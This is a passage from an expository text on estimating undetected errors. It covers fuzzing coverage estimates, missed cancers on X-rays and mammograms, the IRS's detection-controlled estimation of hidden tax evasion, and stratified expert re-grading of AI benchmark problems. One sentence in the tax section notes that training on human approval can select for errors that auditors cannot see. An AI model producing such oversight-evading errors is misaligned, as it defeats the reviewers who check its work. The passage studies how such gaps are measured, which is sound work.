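Suppose a program rejects every file that does not start with the right four-byte code. A fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the code. Until it does, it explores only the part of the program that rejects files, and the number of paths seen exactly once may fall to zero. Once it guesses correctly, it saves the file, and altering the rest of that file may reveal new paths every few seconds. The Good–Turing estimate made just before the correct guess was roughly right for the next input, but it would have greatly underestimated the rate of discovery over the next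 hour.

Böhme argues that the bias fades in a long run, because a fuzzer that rarely finds anything new has little to adapt to. His experiments with AFL on six programs support this, since the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that the bias may not fade steadily, and could level off or even increase again. They also note that earlier evaluations found that estimates of the total reachable code were systematically too low, possibly because of adaptive bias.

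One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of code elements seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. From then on, if all elements are equally likely, the number still unseen will be no larger than the number seen once. AFL had not reached that point after 24 hours on libjpeg-turbo, when it had seen 95 paths exactly once and 42 exactly twice. The rule offers little protection against very rare elements, because a program could contain thousands that the fuzzer has almost no chance of reaching, and they would hardly affect either count.

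Attanayake and colleagues have proposed testing the rule by running the same fuzzer with and without feedback from its finds and checking whether the two estimates agree at that point. Agreement would not prove the estimates right, since both could be wrong in the same way, and for most real programs nobody knows how much code is reachable. They therefore also plan to use artificial programs for which that amount is known, as Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) had suggested in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. For real programs, Liyanage and colleagues propose the simpler check of grouping the same fuzzing data into 15-minute and then 60-minute intervals and comparing the estimates. The choice of interval is arbitrary, so an estimate that changes greatly with it is probably unreliable.

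## Second readings of X-rays and mammograms

For most real programs, nobody ever learns how many errors the testers missed. Radiologists sometimes do find out, because a cancer they overlooked often keeps growing until somebody diagnoses it. Hospitals keep the old images, so another radiologist can check whether the cancer was already visible. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that most other medical specialties can't revisit their past decisions like this, and so have published less about their errors.

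Some of the best data come from breast screening. Women have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every one to three years. An *interval cancer* is one that appears after a normal mammogram but before the next one is due. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that most studies of two-yearly screening found between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens.

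An interval cancer isn't necessarily a radiologist's error, because it may have started growing after the mammogram, or the mammogram may not have shown it. Somebody has to reread the old image to find out, and the answer depends a lot on what that person already knows.

### Three designs

In *blinded double reading*, two radiologists read the same routine images, each without knowing what the other reported. This method doesn't require waiting for a cancer to grow, but when the radiologists disagree, it may be unclear who is right.

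In *blinded re-reading*, researchers mix earlier images of patients later diagnosed with cancer with images of healthy patients, and give them to radiologists who don't know which are which. In *informed re-reading*, the radiologist knows that the patient later had cancer and often knows exactly where. Both methods use the later diagnosis as part of the reference standard, which is better than relying on a second opinion alone, but only blinded re-reading gives the radiologist a task similar to the original one.

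### Double reading of routine cases

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of double reading, excluding those that dealt only with mammography or other screening. Some second readers were blinded to the first report and others had seen it. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% for emergency head CT scans to 22% for scans of children referred to a specialist hospital.

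Part of this range comes from what researchers count as a discrepancy. In one study of injured patients, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the CT reports, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases.

The error rate also depends on what share of images show disease. Brady cites an average error rate of 3–5% in daily practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. These figures can both be right. If 10% of images show an important abnormality and radiologists miss 30% of those, 3% of all reports contain a miss.

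A different mix of patients probably doesn't explain the whole gap between routine checks and blinded studies. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans blind. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. In a routine peer-review programme that Geijer and Geijer describe, groups of radiologists reviewed 11,222 CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations and thought only 2.7% of the reports should change.

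Rates in routine programmes are low partly because the reviewer can usually see the original report. Geijer and Geijer cite a review of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.4% overall and lower when the second reader knew what the first had written. Reviewers may also be reluctant to record an error against a colleague, especially when the case is debatable.

When two radiologists disagree about a clear-cut case, only one of them needs to be wrong, so a given disagreement rate implies an error rate of about half that for each reader. In a study of emergency X-rays, pairs of readers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, and the estimated error rate for each reader was 3–6%. This kind of estimate leaves out errors that both readers made.

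### When both readers miss the same thing

Radiologists learn from similar textbooks and similar cases, so a second radiologist tends to miss the same abnormalities as the first. Some abnormalities are also hard for anyone to see. Geijer and Geijer report a study of nine patients who had a total of 457 lung nodules (small lumps). Single readers found 54% of the nodules on CT scans, and pairs of readers found 67%. If the two readers had missed nodules independently, each pair would have found 79%.

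As with software inspectors, this dependence would make a capture–recapture estimate far too low. The pair found about 306 nodules, and the two-inspector formula implies that they missed only 19, but they missed about 151.

In the same study, a single reader using software that marks possible nodules found 79% of the nodules, more than two radiologists found without it. The software also produced more false alarms, but the result suggests that a second check that works differently from the first can be more useful than a second reader with the same training.

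Second readers also found fewer discrepancies when they had the same specialty as the first reader. Neuroradiologists at one institution re-read 1,000 of each other's cases and found clinically significant discrepancies in 2%. Specialist neuroradiologists re-read 506 brain scans that general radiologists had reported and found major discrepancies in 13%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from shared blind spots, because neuroradiologists may simply make fewer errors and doctors may have sent them the harder scans.

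The 13% could also be too high. Geijer and Geijer warn that the specialist's reading was usually also the reference standard, so every disagreement counted as an error by the first reader. In the study of children's scans, the specialist's reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a known final diagnosis, so about a tenth of the supposed errors may not have been errors.

### Looking back after a cancer appears

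The Mayo Lung Project gave high-risk patients chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months, more often than any previous lung-cancer screening programme, according to Taylor (1981). Brady reports that when Muhm and colleagues later re-examined the X-rays of patients whose cancers had been found by screening, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier images. One had been visible for 53 months.

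The 90% figure includes every cancer that left even a faint trace on any earlier X-ray, and a patient screened every four months for 53 months has about 13 X-rays. It therefore doesn't show that the original readers should have caught 90% of these cancers earlier. Other reviews of chest X-rays found much lower rates. Brady lists one from 1981 in which 40% of lung cancers had been visible but unreported, and one from 1999 in which radiologists had missed 19%.

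The error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. In *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 people with newly diagnosed lung cancer and found that 30 had earlier abnormalities that nobody had recognised. But only 76 of the 100 had any earlier chest imaging, so the rate among patients whose cancer a radiologist could have missed was at least 39%.

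Later screening used CT scans, which show far more detail. CancerNetwork's *Lessons Learned From Large Lung Cancer Screening Program* reports on 1,026 people who had repeat scans at the Mayo Clinic. In 20% of cases, radiologists looking back at the previous year's scan could see a nodule they had missed. Most of these nodules were small, and most small nodules are harmless, so the rate of missed cancers was far lower than 20%.

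*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe, wrongly, that they would have predicted it. In informed re-reading, the radiologist can look straight at the right spot instead of searching the whole image, and is more likely to interpret an ambiguous shadow there as cancer. The original radiologist had probably seen many similar shadows in healthy patients.

### Blinded and informed readings of the same mammograms

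In a 1993 study that Brady cites, radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with cancer. They found evidence of cancer in 41% of cases when they were blinded to the later findings and 75% when they knew about them.

In *Interval breast cancers in screening* (Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues, 2007), six radiologists read 100 mammograms, 20 of them from women who later had interval cancers. They read them first blind, then knowing that they were reviewing interval cancers, and finally with the mammograms taken at diagnosis. On average, they classed 24% of the interval cancers as screening errors in the first reading, 33% in the second and 42% in the third. They also classed 6%, 10% and 20% as "minimal signs", meaning that something was visible but too subtle for the original reader to be clearly at fault.

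Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, finds 500 cancers, and later learns of 200 interval cancers. Applying these percentages to the 200 gives:

| What the reviewers know | Screening errors | Screening errors and minimal signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 60 |
| That they are reviewing interval cancers | 66 | 86 |
| What the later mammograms show | 84 | 124 |

The programme could therefore report anywhere from 48 to 124 avoidable misses from the same mammograms and original readings. Counting only the cancers it found and the avoidable misses, its detection rate would be 91% with the lowest figure and 80% with the highest.

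Even 48 could be too high, because the six radiologists also classed 19% of the 80 negative mammograms as screening errors. Some of the interval cancers may therefore have been flagged by chance. If a mark anywhere on the mammogram counted, and reviewers marked every visible cancer plus 19% of the other mammograms, only about 6% of the interval cancers (12 of 200) would have been visible. If the mark had to be where the cancer later appeared, few would have been flagged by chance and the figure would stay close to 48.

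Like the original readers, blinded reviewers overlook some visible cancers, so their figure is too low as a count of all visible cancers. It is a better guide to how many cancers another ordinary reader would have caught. Ciatto and colleagues favour blinded review, but their percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 20 interval cancers. Individual radiologists' blinded figures ranged from 10% to 40% (two to eight cancers).

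Larger reviews show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Across the studies that Houssami and Hunter collected, reviewers classed between 13.6% and 35% of interval cancers as missed, with most figures between 20% and 25%. In four Italian reviews where the cancers were hidden among normal mammograms, the figures were 15% to 22%. The 35% came from an informed review in Norway, where six radiologists discussed each case while looking at both the earlier and the later mammograms. But *True and missed interval cancer*, another informed review, found only 24%, so review design doesn't fully explain the differences.

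In Trento, one of the four Italian programmes, the internal panel showed little sign of being lenient towards its colleagues. It classed 17% of 103 interval cancers as missed, while a panel of outside radiologists classed 18% as missed.

Blinding can raise the estimated miss rate. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, had five outside radiologists review images from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. For 91 cancers found in the next screening round, the estimated miss rate was 42.9% in the blinded review and 18.7% in the informed review.

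The blinded review used a very low threshold. A cancer counted as missed if at least two of the five radiologists scored the earlier images 2 or more out of 5, where 2 meant "probably benign". Under the same rule, 47.8% of the images from women who stayed healthy counted as suspicious. When the rule required at least three radiologists to give a score of 3 or more, the blinded miss rate for the 91 cancers fell to 15.4%.

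Hindsight also had little chance to raise the informed figure, because the radiologists did not look again at images that all five had given the lowest score. They counted those cancers as not visible, so the informed review could remove cases from the blinded readers' list of suspicious images but not add any that all five had overlooked.

### Errors that follow-up does not reveal

Many reviews examine only interval cancers, which can leave out most of the errors. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis trial, the informed review found 18 missed cancers, but only one was an interval cancer. The other 17 went unnoticed until the next screening round.

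Other missed cancers are never discovered, because they grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first, or because the patient moves away or never appears in a cancer registry. Follow-up therefore reveals errors that soon cause harm much more reliably than other errors.

Longer follow-up reveals more errors, but also more cancers that weren't visible at the time of screening. The Irish screening programme had 5.8 interval cancers per 10,000 screens in the first year after a mammogram and 13.4 in the second. Houssami and Hunter don't give the share of these that were missed, but reviewers in a Dutch programme classed 31% of first-year interval cancers and 19% of second-year ones as missed. Applying the Dutch percentages to the Irish rates gives about 1.8 missed cancers per 10,000 screens after one year and a total of 4.4 after two.

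The 4.4 is equivalent to a residual error rate of about 0.04%. The rate is low mainly because few women who attend screening have cancer, and it would be higher if it included cancers found at the next round.

Hospitals that have no system for reviewing old images will notice even fewer missed findings. *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched reports on 135,251 examinations for phrases such as "visible in retrospect". In 0.71% of them, a radiologist had noted a finding missed in an earlier report. A miss was counted only if the patient had another scan and the next radiologist noticed the finding, checked the old image and recorded the miss.

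Confirming that a radiologist was right to pass an image also takes years. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* treated a mammogram as free of cancer only if the woman had two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up for interval cancers. This strict standard still depends on later radiologists, who might miss the same slow-growing cancer.

### AI readings of earlier mammograms

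AI programs make blinded re-reading much cheaper because they can re-read a whole screening archive without data on which women later had cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports a re-reading of this kind in Norway. The 10% of examinations with the highest AI risk scores included 38% of the interval cancers, almost four times as many as expected by chance.

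A high score is only useful if the AI has marked the actual cancer. It might have marked a harmless spot in a breast that later developed cancer in a different spot, and a radiologist who followed up the mark would have found nothing. The Norwegian study did not compare the marks with the cancers' locations.

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, did make this comparison, for 46 interval cancers. They knew from biopsies where each cancer was. They compared the images taken at diagnosis with the AI's marks on the earlier images and judged by eye whether the highest-scoring region overlapped the cancer. The AI gave 27 of the 46 examinations an intermediate or high score, but it marked the right place in only 16 (35% of all 46 cancers) and the wrong place in the other 11.

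An overlap in either of the two standard views of the breast counted as a match. In ten of the 16 cases, the mark matched in only one view, so requiring a match in both would have reduced the share from 35% to 13%.

Three radiologists also reviewed the images and classed eight of the 46 cancers as clearly missed and ten as showing subtle but significant signs. The AI had correctly marked ten of these 18, or 22% of all the interval cancers, and Moshina and colleagues conclude that about 20% could potentially be diagnosed earlier with AI. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% is about 12% to 36%. Hindsight may have inflated the 22%, because the radiologists, unlike the AI, knew where the cancers were when they judged which were visible.

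*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists classed 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%) from a Swiss programme as potentially missed. This category covered any visible sign of cancer, so the rate is not directly comparable with the eight of 46 (17%) in Norway. Adding the ten subtle cases to the Norwegian figure raises it to 39%.

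The AI did worse in an American study of patients with past breast surgery or clips left from a biopsy. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers. The AI had given ten of them an intermediate or elevated score, but it had marked the cancer in three and a different part of the breast in seven. Scars and clips may have interfered with its readings, so these results may not apply to most women.

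A blinded review that doesn't ask human readers to mark a cancer's location will credit them with some cancers they didn't see. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared an AI with 1,258 readers from the British screening programme. The readers' average detection rate was 87.5% when they only had to pick out the right breast and 83.2% when they had to mark the cancer itself. The AI's rate fell less, from 88.7% to 87.5%.

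The number of cancers an AI could catch also depends on how many mammograms it is allowed to flag. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, an earlier Swedish study, radiologists viewed each screening mammogram before seeing the later one, to limit hindsight bias, and then checked whether the AI had marked the cancer. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the results. Of 429 interval cancers, 83 (19.3%) had the highest risk score, were at least faintly visible and had a mark in the right place. The potential reduction in interval cancers fell to 11.2% if the AI could recall only 4% of the women screened, and to 4.7% if it could recall only 1%.

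## Tax audits that miss evasion

Unlike a cancer on a scan, untaxed income is sometimes hidden on purpose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has nevertheless spent decades estimating how much tax goes unpaid, including tax on income that its auditors failed to find. The *tax gap* is its term for the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

The hardest part to estimate is the tax lost when people file a return but report too little income or deduct too much. Researchers using audit data usually call all of this evasion, even though some of it is honest error, because the data rarely show what a taxpayer intended.

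### Random audits

Ordinary audits are a poor guide to overall evasion because the IRS mostly picks returns that look suspicious. It therefore also audits a random sample. In the older Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, examiners checked each sampled return line by line. Its successor, the National Research Program, was designed to be about as thorough at a lower cost. The samples include extra returns from groups of special interest, such as business owners or high earners, and the IRS weights the results to represent everyone who files.

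Auditing a random sample of returns doesn't reveal evasion that the examiner overlooks. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, describes a 1976 IRS study in which examiners with extra records about the taxpayers rechecked some of the returns after the usual audits and found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed. The IRS used this study and several smaller ones to set multipliers for the evasion that later audits found in each category of income and deductions. The multipliers ranged from 1, meaning auditors find everything, to 3.28, meaning they find less than a third.

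The second examiners depended on those records, though. If a customer paid a builder in cash and nobody wrote it down, both examiners would probably have missed it.

### Detection-controlled estimation

Feinstein developed *detection-controlled estimation*, which uses the fact that some examiners find much more evasion than others on similar returns. It doesn't require anyone to audit a return twice. In his data from 1982 and 1985, individual examiners found evasion on anywhere from 25% to over 90% of the returns they audited.

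The method has two equations. The first describes how much return *i* understates. Write *x*ᵢ for the taxpayer's characteristics, such as income, age and whether they own a business, and *Y*ᵢ for the amount of income missing from the return. Then

$$Y_i^* = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad Y_i = \max(0,\, Y_i^*).$$

The weights *β* measure how strongly each characteristic affects evasion, and *ε*ᵢ is normally distributed random variation. If the propensity to evade, *Y*ᵢ*, is negative, the return is honest.

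The second equation describes the fraction *D*ᵢ of the missing income that examiner *j* finds:

$$D_i^* = z_i\gamma + \mu_j + \eta_i, \qquad D_i = \min\bigl(1,\, \max(0,\, D_i^*)\bigr).$$

Here *z*ᵢ covers the complexity of the return and the examiner's seniority, *γ* contains their weights, *η*ᵢ is additional random variation, and *μ*ⱼ is examiner *j*'s tendency to find evasion. Feinstein estimated *μ*ⱼ for the 43 examiners in each year who audited at least 15 of the returns.

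The data contain only the amount found, *A*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ*D*ᵢ. If an examiner finds nothing, the return may be honest or the examiner may have missed everything. The probability of finding nothing is

$$P(A_i = 0) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i\beta}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i\gamma + \mu_j}{\sigma_\eta}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the *σ*s are the standard deviations of the two random terms. The first Φ is the probability that the taxpayer evaded, and the second is the probability that the examiner would find at least some of it.

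If the examiner finds $1,000 of evasion, that could be all of $1,000, half of $2,000 or a tenth of $10,000. The model adds up the probabilities of all such combinations. A computer then searches for the values of *β*, *γ*, *μ* and the *σ*s that make the actual findings most likely.

### A strict and a lenient examiner

Suppose two examiners each audit 1,000 randomly assigned returns. The strict one finds $900,000 of unreported income and the lenient one finds $450,000. Since the assignment was random, the two batches probably contain about the same amount of unreported income, so the lenient examiner finds about half as much of it as the strict one does. But this doesn't tell us how much either of them misses:

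| Share the strict examiner finds | Share the lenient examiner finds | Unreported income in each batch | Multiplier for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $900,000 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 37.5% | $1,200,000 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 25% | $1,800,000 | 2.67 |

The right row depends on how good the strict examiner is. The IRS's current version of the method assumes that the best examiners find everything, which corresponds to the first row.

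The method also needs the two batches to be similar. Suppose a manager had given the more suspicious returns to the strict examiner, and both examiners found all the evasion in their batches. The model would wrongly attribute the difference in their results to evasion the lenient examiner missed, and estimate that amount at $450,000. Adjusting for taxpayers' characteristics helps only if the data include whatever made the manager suspicious.

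Feinstein also assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. If $300,000 of the strict examiner's findings were legal deductions, the model would count them as evasion and add similar amounts to its estimate of what the lenient examiner missed.

Now suppose that each batch also contains $600,000 of income in foreign accounts that neither examiner can trace. They still find $900,000 and $450,000. If we assume that the strict examiner finds everything, we still estimate $900,000 per batch, but the true figure is $1.5 million. More examiners wouldn't help unless some of them occasionally found such accounts.

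### How good the best examiners are

Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of all evasion on average. The multipliers were 1.94 (±0.42) for 1982 and 1.96 (±0.49) for 1985. For individuals who filed returns in 1982, this implied $47.0 billion in evaded tax, close to the IRS's own estimate of $46.2 billion.

This agreement is somewhat reassuring, because the IRS's multipliers came largely from the 1976 re-examinations and not from differences between examiners. But both methods start from the same kind of audit, so both would miss evasion that leaves no trace.

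Feinstein warns that the average detection rate is much harder to estimate than the differences between examiners. In one version of the model, the data determine only the product of the average evasion frequency and the average detection rate, the same problem as with a single software inspector's counts. Other versions can separate the two only by making assumptions about how evasion and detection vary. The estimated detection rate of the "best" examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions.

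Some of the results look odd. Senior examiners found 37% of evasion in 1982 and 52% in 1985, while the rate for other examiners fell from 50% to 34%. Examiners also appeared in the model to be worse at finding false deductions than unreported income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners caught all false deductions, the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77.

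The IRS's later estimates depend even more on the model. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg et al., 2025) applied the method from the IRS's 2019 tax-gap study to random audits for 2008–2013. Examiners had found unreported income equal to 3.8% of people's true income, and the model added another 6.9%, so no examiner found nearly two thirds of the estimated evasion. Estimates for particular types of income can also change a lot with the method. The estimated share of capital gains that people failed to report rose from 13% under an older version to 23% under the newer one, apparently mainly because the IRS had changed which types of income it grouped together.

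### Offshore accounts

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on secret foreign bank accounts, and tens of thousands of Americans disclosed theirs. Some of them had already been randomly audited, so their disclosures could show what the examiner had missed, much as a later diagnosis does in radiology.

Guyton and colleagues, two of whom work at the IRS, compiled two lists of likely evaders. One had 50,020 people who had joined programmes that let them pay penalties and avoid prosecution. The other had 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. On the first list, 98 people had previously been randomly audited by an examiner who checked whether they had declared their foreign accounts. Examiners flagged fewer than five of them. On the second list, 41 people had been audited in this way, and examiners again flagged fewer than five.

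These rates are low partly because of how the lists came about. People whose secret accounts were found by an examiner would normally have started reporting them, and so wouldn't have appeared on the lists later. Even if examiners had caught half of all offshore evaders, the lists might have included almost none of the people they caught.

Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample, including people who never appeared on either list. Examiners almost never found undeclared accounts in that sample either, while nearly 7% of taxpayers in the top 0.01% by income were on the lists. This comparison is more convincing because the random sample would still include anyone examiners had caught.

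Even a very good examiner would have struggled to find these offshore accounts, because foreign banks didn't routinely report American customers' income to the IRS until 2014. In 78% of 178 prosecuted cases, the owner had also held the money through at least one shell company, trust or similar structure.

### Income from private businesses

Many American businesses don't pay corporate income tax. Their profits pass through to the owners' personal tax returns. These *pass-through* businesses are mainly partnerships and S corporations. If one understates its profit, the owner's return can match the business's paperwork and still be wrong. To find the error, an examiner has to audit the business as well, and examiners in the random programme rarely did.

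The examiners found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of their pass-through income. For sole proprietors, whose accounts the examiners did check, the figure was 36.7%. A separate programme of random audits for 2003 and 2004 examined 4,515 S corporations directly and found they had understated their profits by 19.5%.

Even those audits may have missed a lot of evasion. Among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1% by income, examiners found that only about 5% of profit had gone unreported. But high-income owners of large S corporations were the most likely to use "micro-captive" insurance, in which a business pays premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner controls and deducts them as an expense. An internal IRS review judged that most of the arrangements disclosed to it were abusive, though not all such arrangements are illegal.

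Ordinary audits provide more evidence that random audits missed evasion at the top. They covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and examiners recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone they didn't audit evaded nothing, this group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05%.

Taxpayers in this group dispute more than half of the extra tax that examiners recommend, so some of the $967 million may not be evasion. But even if appeals eliminated half of it, the remaining 0.6% would be over ten times the random-audit figure. That figure is imprecise for such a small group, but according to Guyton and colleagues, it is not so imprecise that ordinary audits could plausibly have caught half of the group's evasion.

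### Who can afford to hide income

Guyton and colleagues suggest a reason hidden evasion would be concentrated among the rich. In their model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. Suppose an adviser charges $50,000 to set up a foreign company, and a taxpayer with a 40% tax rate wants to hide 5% of their income. Hiding it would save $4,000 in tax for someone who earns $200,000, which is less than the adviser's fee, but $400,000 for someone who earns $20 million.

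Frequent audits can make concealment more attractive if auditors can't detect it. The IRS audits the rich more often than most people, so the rich have more to gain from a method of evasion that survives an audit. Tax evaders create these adaptively hidden errors deliberately, whereas training on human approval can select for such errors without anyone intending it.

Concealment can also make evasion appear to fall. Suppose the strict examiner from the earlier example really does find all $900,000 of unreported income in a batch and the lenient one finds half. If taxpayers then move $400,000 of each batch's unreported income offshore, the examiners will find $500,000 and $250,000. The estimate will drop from $900,000 to $500,000 per batch, although people are evading as much as before.

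### The size of the correction

Guyton and colleagues correct for offshore evasion by starting from an estimate that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007. They assume that 95% of it was hidden and earned a 6% taxable return, which gives about $60 billion of unreported income. More cautious assumptions give $29 billion and more aggressive ones give $165 billion. For pass-through businesses, their main assumption is that 20% of business profit went unreported, in line with the S corporation audits, and that this rate was the same at every income level. The total is about $130 billion.

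The effect on the top 1% is large. This table shows the share of their true income that they failed to report:

| Starting estimate | Before correction | Cautious | Main | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what random audits found | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| After detection-controlled estimation | 12.4% | 14.1% | 17.1% | 21.8% |

The corrections add only 11% to 29% to the standard IRS estimate of unreported income for the whole population. An estimate can therefore be roughly right in total but far too low for the people who are best at hiding their income.

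Later data support some of the assumptions about offshore wealth. After foreign banks began reporting to the IRS, researchers found about $2 trillion of American wealth in tax havens, roughly what the $1,058 billion would have become if it had grown by 8% a year. About 33% of it belonged to the top 0.01%, close to the 36% in the main scenario. But these data can't show how much of the wealth was hidden in 2007.

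### Objections and replies

The correction could count some income twice, because detection-controlled estimation is already supposed to add what examiners missed. Guyton and colleagues argue that examiners found offshore accounts too rarely for differences between examiners to have revealed how many there were. The risk is more serious for business income, which examiners did sometimes find, so Guyton and colleagues subtract the estimated overlap there before adding their correction.

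It can also be unclear what counts as evasion. Partnerships can divide income among partners in ways that greatly reduce tax, and some of these arrangements are legal. The IRS's last random audits of partnerships covered 1982, so the correction relies heavily on S corporations, which may behave differently.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Guyton and colleagues estimated the income that audits had missed by multiplying the amount that examiners had found on each return. They estimated that offshore and pass-through evasion raised the top 1%'s unreported income by 50%. Their method assigned no additional unreported income to people on whose returns examiners had found nothing, and a great deal to people with large findings. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter, among others, criticised this as unrealistic. Guyton and colleagues now agree, though they say it is unclear which way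 it biases the totals. Their main scenario instead spreads the missing income in proportion to people's corrected income of each type.

Spreading the missing income in the same way as the evasion that examiners found would instead change the estimated evasion rate of the top 0.1% by about ten percentage points. Detection-controlled estimation also raises the top 1%'s rate from 2.3% to 12.4%, a bigger increase than the main offshore and pass-through correction produces from either starting point.

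In their work on inequality, Auten and Splinter assume that about 18% of unreported income belongs to the top 1%. According to Guyton and colleagues, Auten and Splinter defend this figure by saying that they calibrated their simulation to audit data. Guyton and colleagues estimate that the share is between 22% and 39%, and reply that the audit data leave out most offshore and pass-through evasion.

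Guyton and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, since audit data can't show how much evasion the audits missed. But their own estimates span a wide range, and the dispute matters less for inequality than one might expect. The top 1% receive 20.3% of reported income, and between 20.3% and 22.4% of income when estimated unreported income is included.

The audits in the study are also old. Offshore evasion has probably become harder since 2014, while the IRS's audit rate for pass-through businesses fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%. Even under the cautious assumptions and with no offshore evasion, adding pass-through evasion to what random audits found raises the top 1%'s rate from 2.3% to 4.3%.

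### The official tax gap

The IRS projects a gross tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. People who didn't file a return on time account for $63 billion of this, and the rest is tax that people failed to report or reported but didn't pay on time. The projection builds on older estimates because detailed audit data take years to collect and analyse. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives the official estimate for 2014–2016 as $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax owed. Late payments and enforcement reduced the gap to $428 billion a year.

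The IRS (2023) said it reports no standard errors for its 2020 and 2021 tax gap projections because it combines several methods and then projects the results forward. It also warned that the projections don't represent the full extent of possible evasion. An archived IRS release lists offshore activity and digital assets among the categories the estimates don't fully cover. The Tax Adviser's *Projected tax gap jumps to $688 billion for tax year 2021* also lists corporate income tax and abuse of pandemic tax credits as omissions.

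## Expert re-grading of benchmark problems that passed human screening

The IRS's weighted random audits are an example of *stratified sampling*, which can be used to estimate the rate of errors left in any work that has passed review. Someone sorts the passed outputs into groups by how likely they seem to be wrong, and experts re-grade a random sample from each group. The estimate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size.

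AI companies need this kind of check because they measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic marking. In 2026, audits found many faulty problems in two coding benchmarks and a mathematics benchmark, even though experts had carefully screened the mathematics benchmark and one of the coding benchmarks. The coding audits closely examined only suspicious problems, so they can't show how many of the others are faulty.

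### Weighting the groups

Suppose 10,000 outputs have passed review, and 1,000 of them look risky, perhaps because the reviewers hesitated over them. Experts re-grade 200 of these high-risk outputs and 200 of the other 9,000. They find 30 wrong outputs in the high-risk sample (15%) and two in the low-risk sample (1%). That implies about 150 wrong outputs in the high-risk group and 90 in the low-risk group, so the residual error rate is about 240 in 10,000, or 2.4%.

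Pooling the samples would give 32 wrong out of 400, or 8%. This is more than three times too high because half of the pooled sample came from a group that contains only a tenth of the outputs.

In general, write *W*ₖ for group *k*'s share of the passed outputs, *n*ₖ for the number that experts re-grade and *r̂*ₖ for the share of those that they find wrong. The estimate and its standard error are

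$$\hat{r} = \sum_k W_k \hat{r}_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{W_k^2\, \hat{r}_k (1-\hat{r}_k)}{n_k}}.$$

The standard error in the example is 0.68 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.3 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where each wrong output in the sample represents 45 in the group. One more error in that sample would have raised the estimate from 2.4% to 2.85%. Because the sample contained only two errors, the interval should be lopsided, and methods designed for small counts give roughly 1.5% to 4.8%.

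### Dividing the experts' time

The most precise way to divide a fixed number of re-grades is to make each *n*ₖ proportional to

$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}.$$

For 400 re-grades, the formula gives about 114 from the high-risk group and 286 from the low-risk group. This reduces the margin only slightly, from ±1.3 points to ±1.2. A simple random sample of 400 outputs, without grouping, would have a margin of about ±1.5. Grouping helps more when a small group contains nearly all the errors. The formula uses the error rates that the experts are trying to measure, so they have to guess them first or take a small pilot sample.

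An organisation that mainly wants to find and fix errors should do roughly the opposite. A re-grade in the high-risk group is 15 times as likely to find an error, so it makes sense to start there and perhaps re-grade nothing else. But experts who re-grade only that group learn nothing about the 90 or so wrong outputs in the other group.

### When a sample contains no errors

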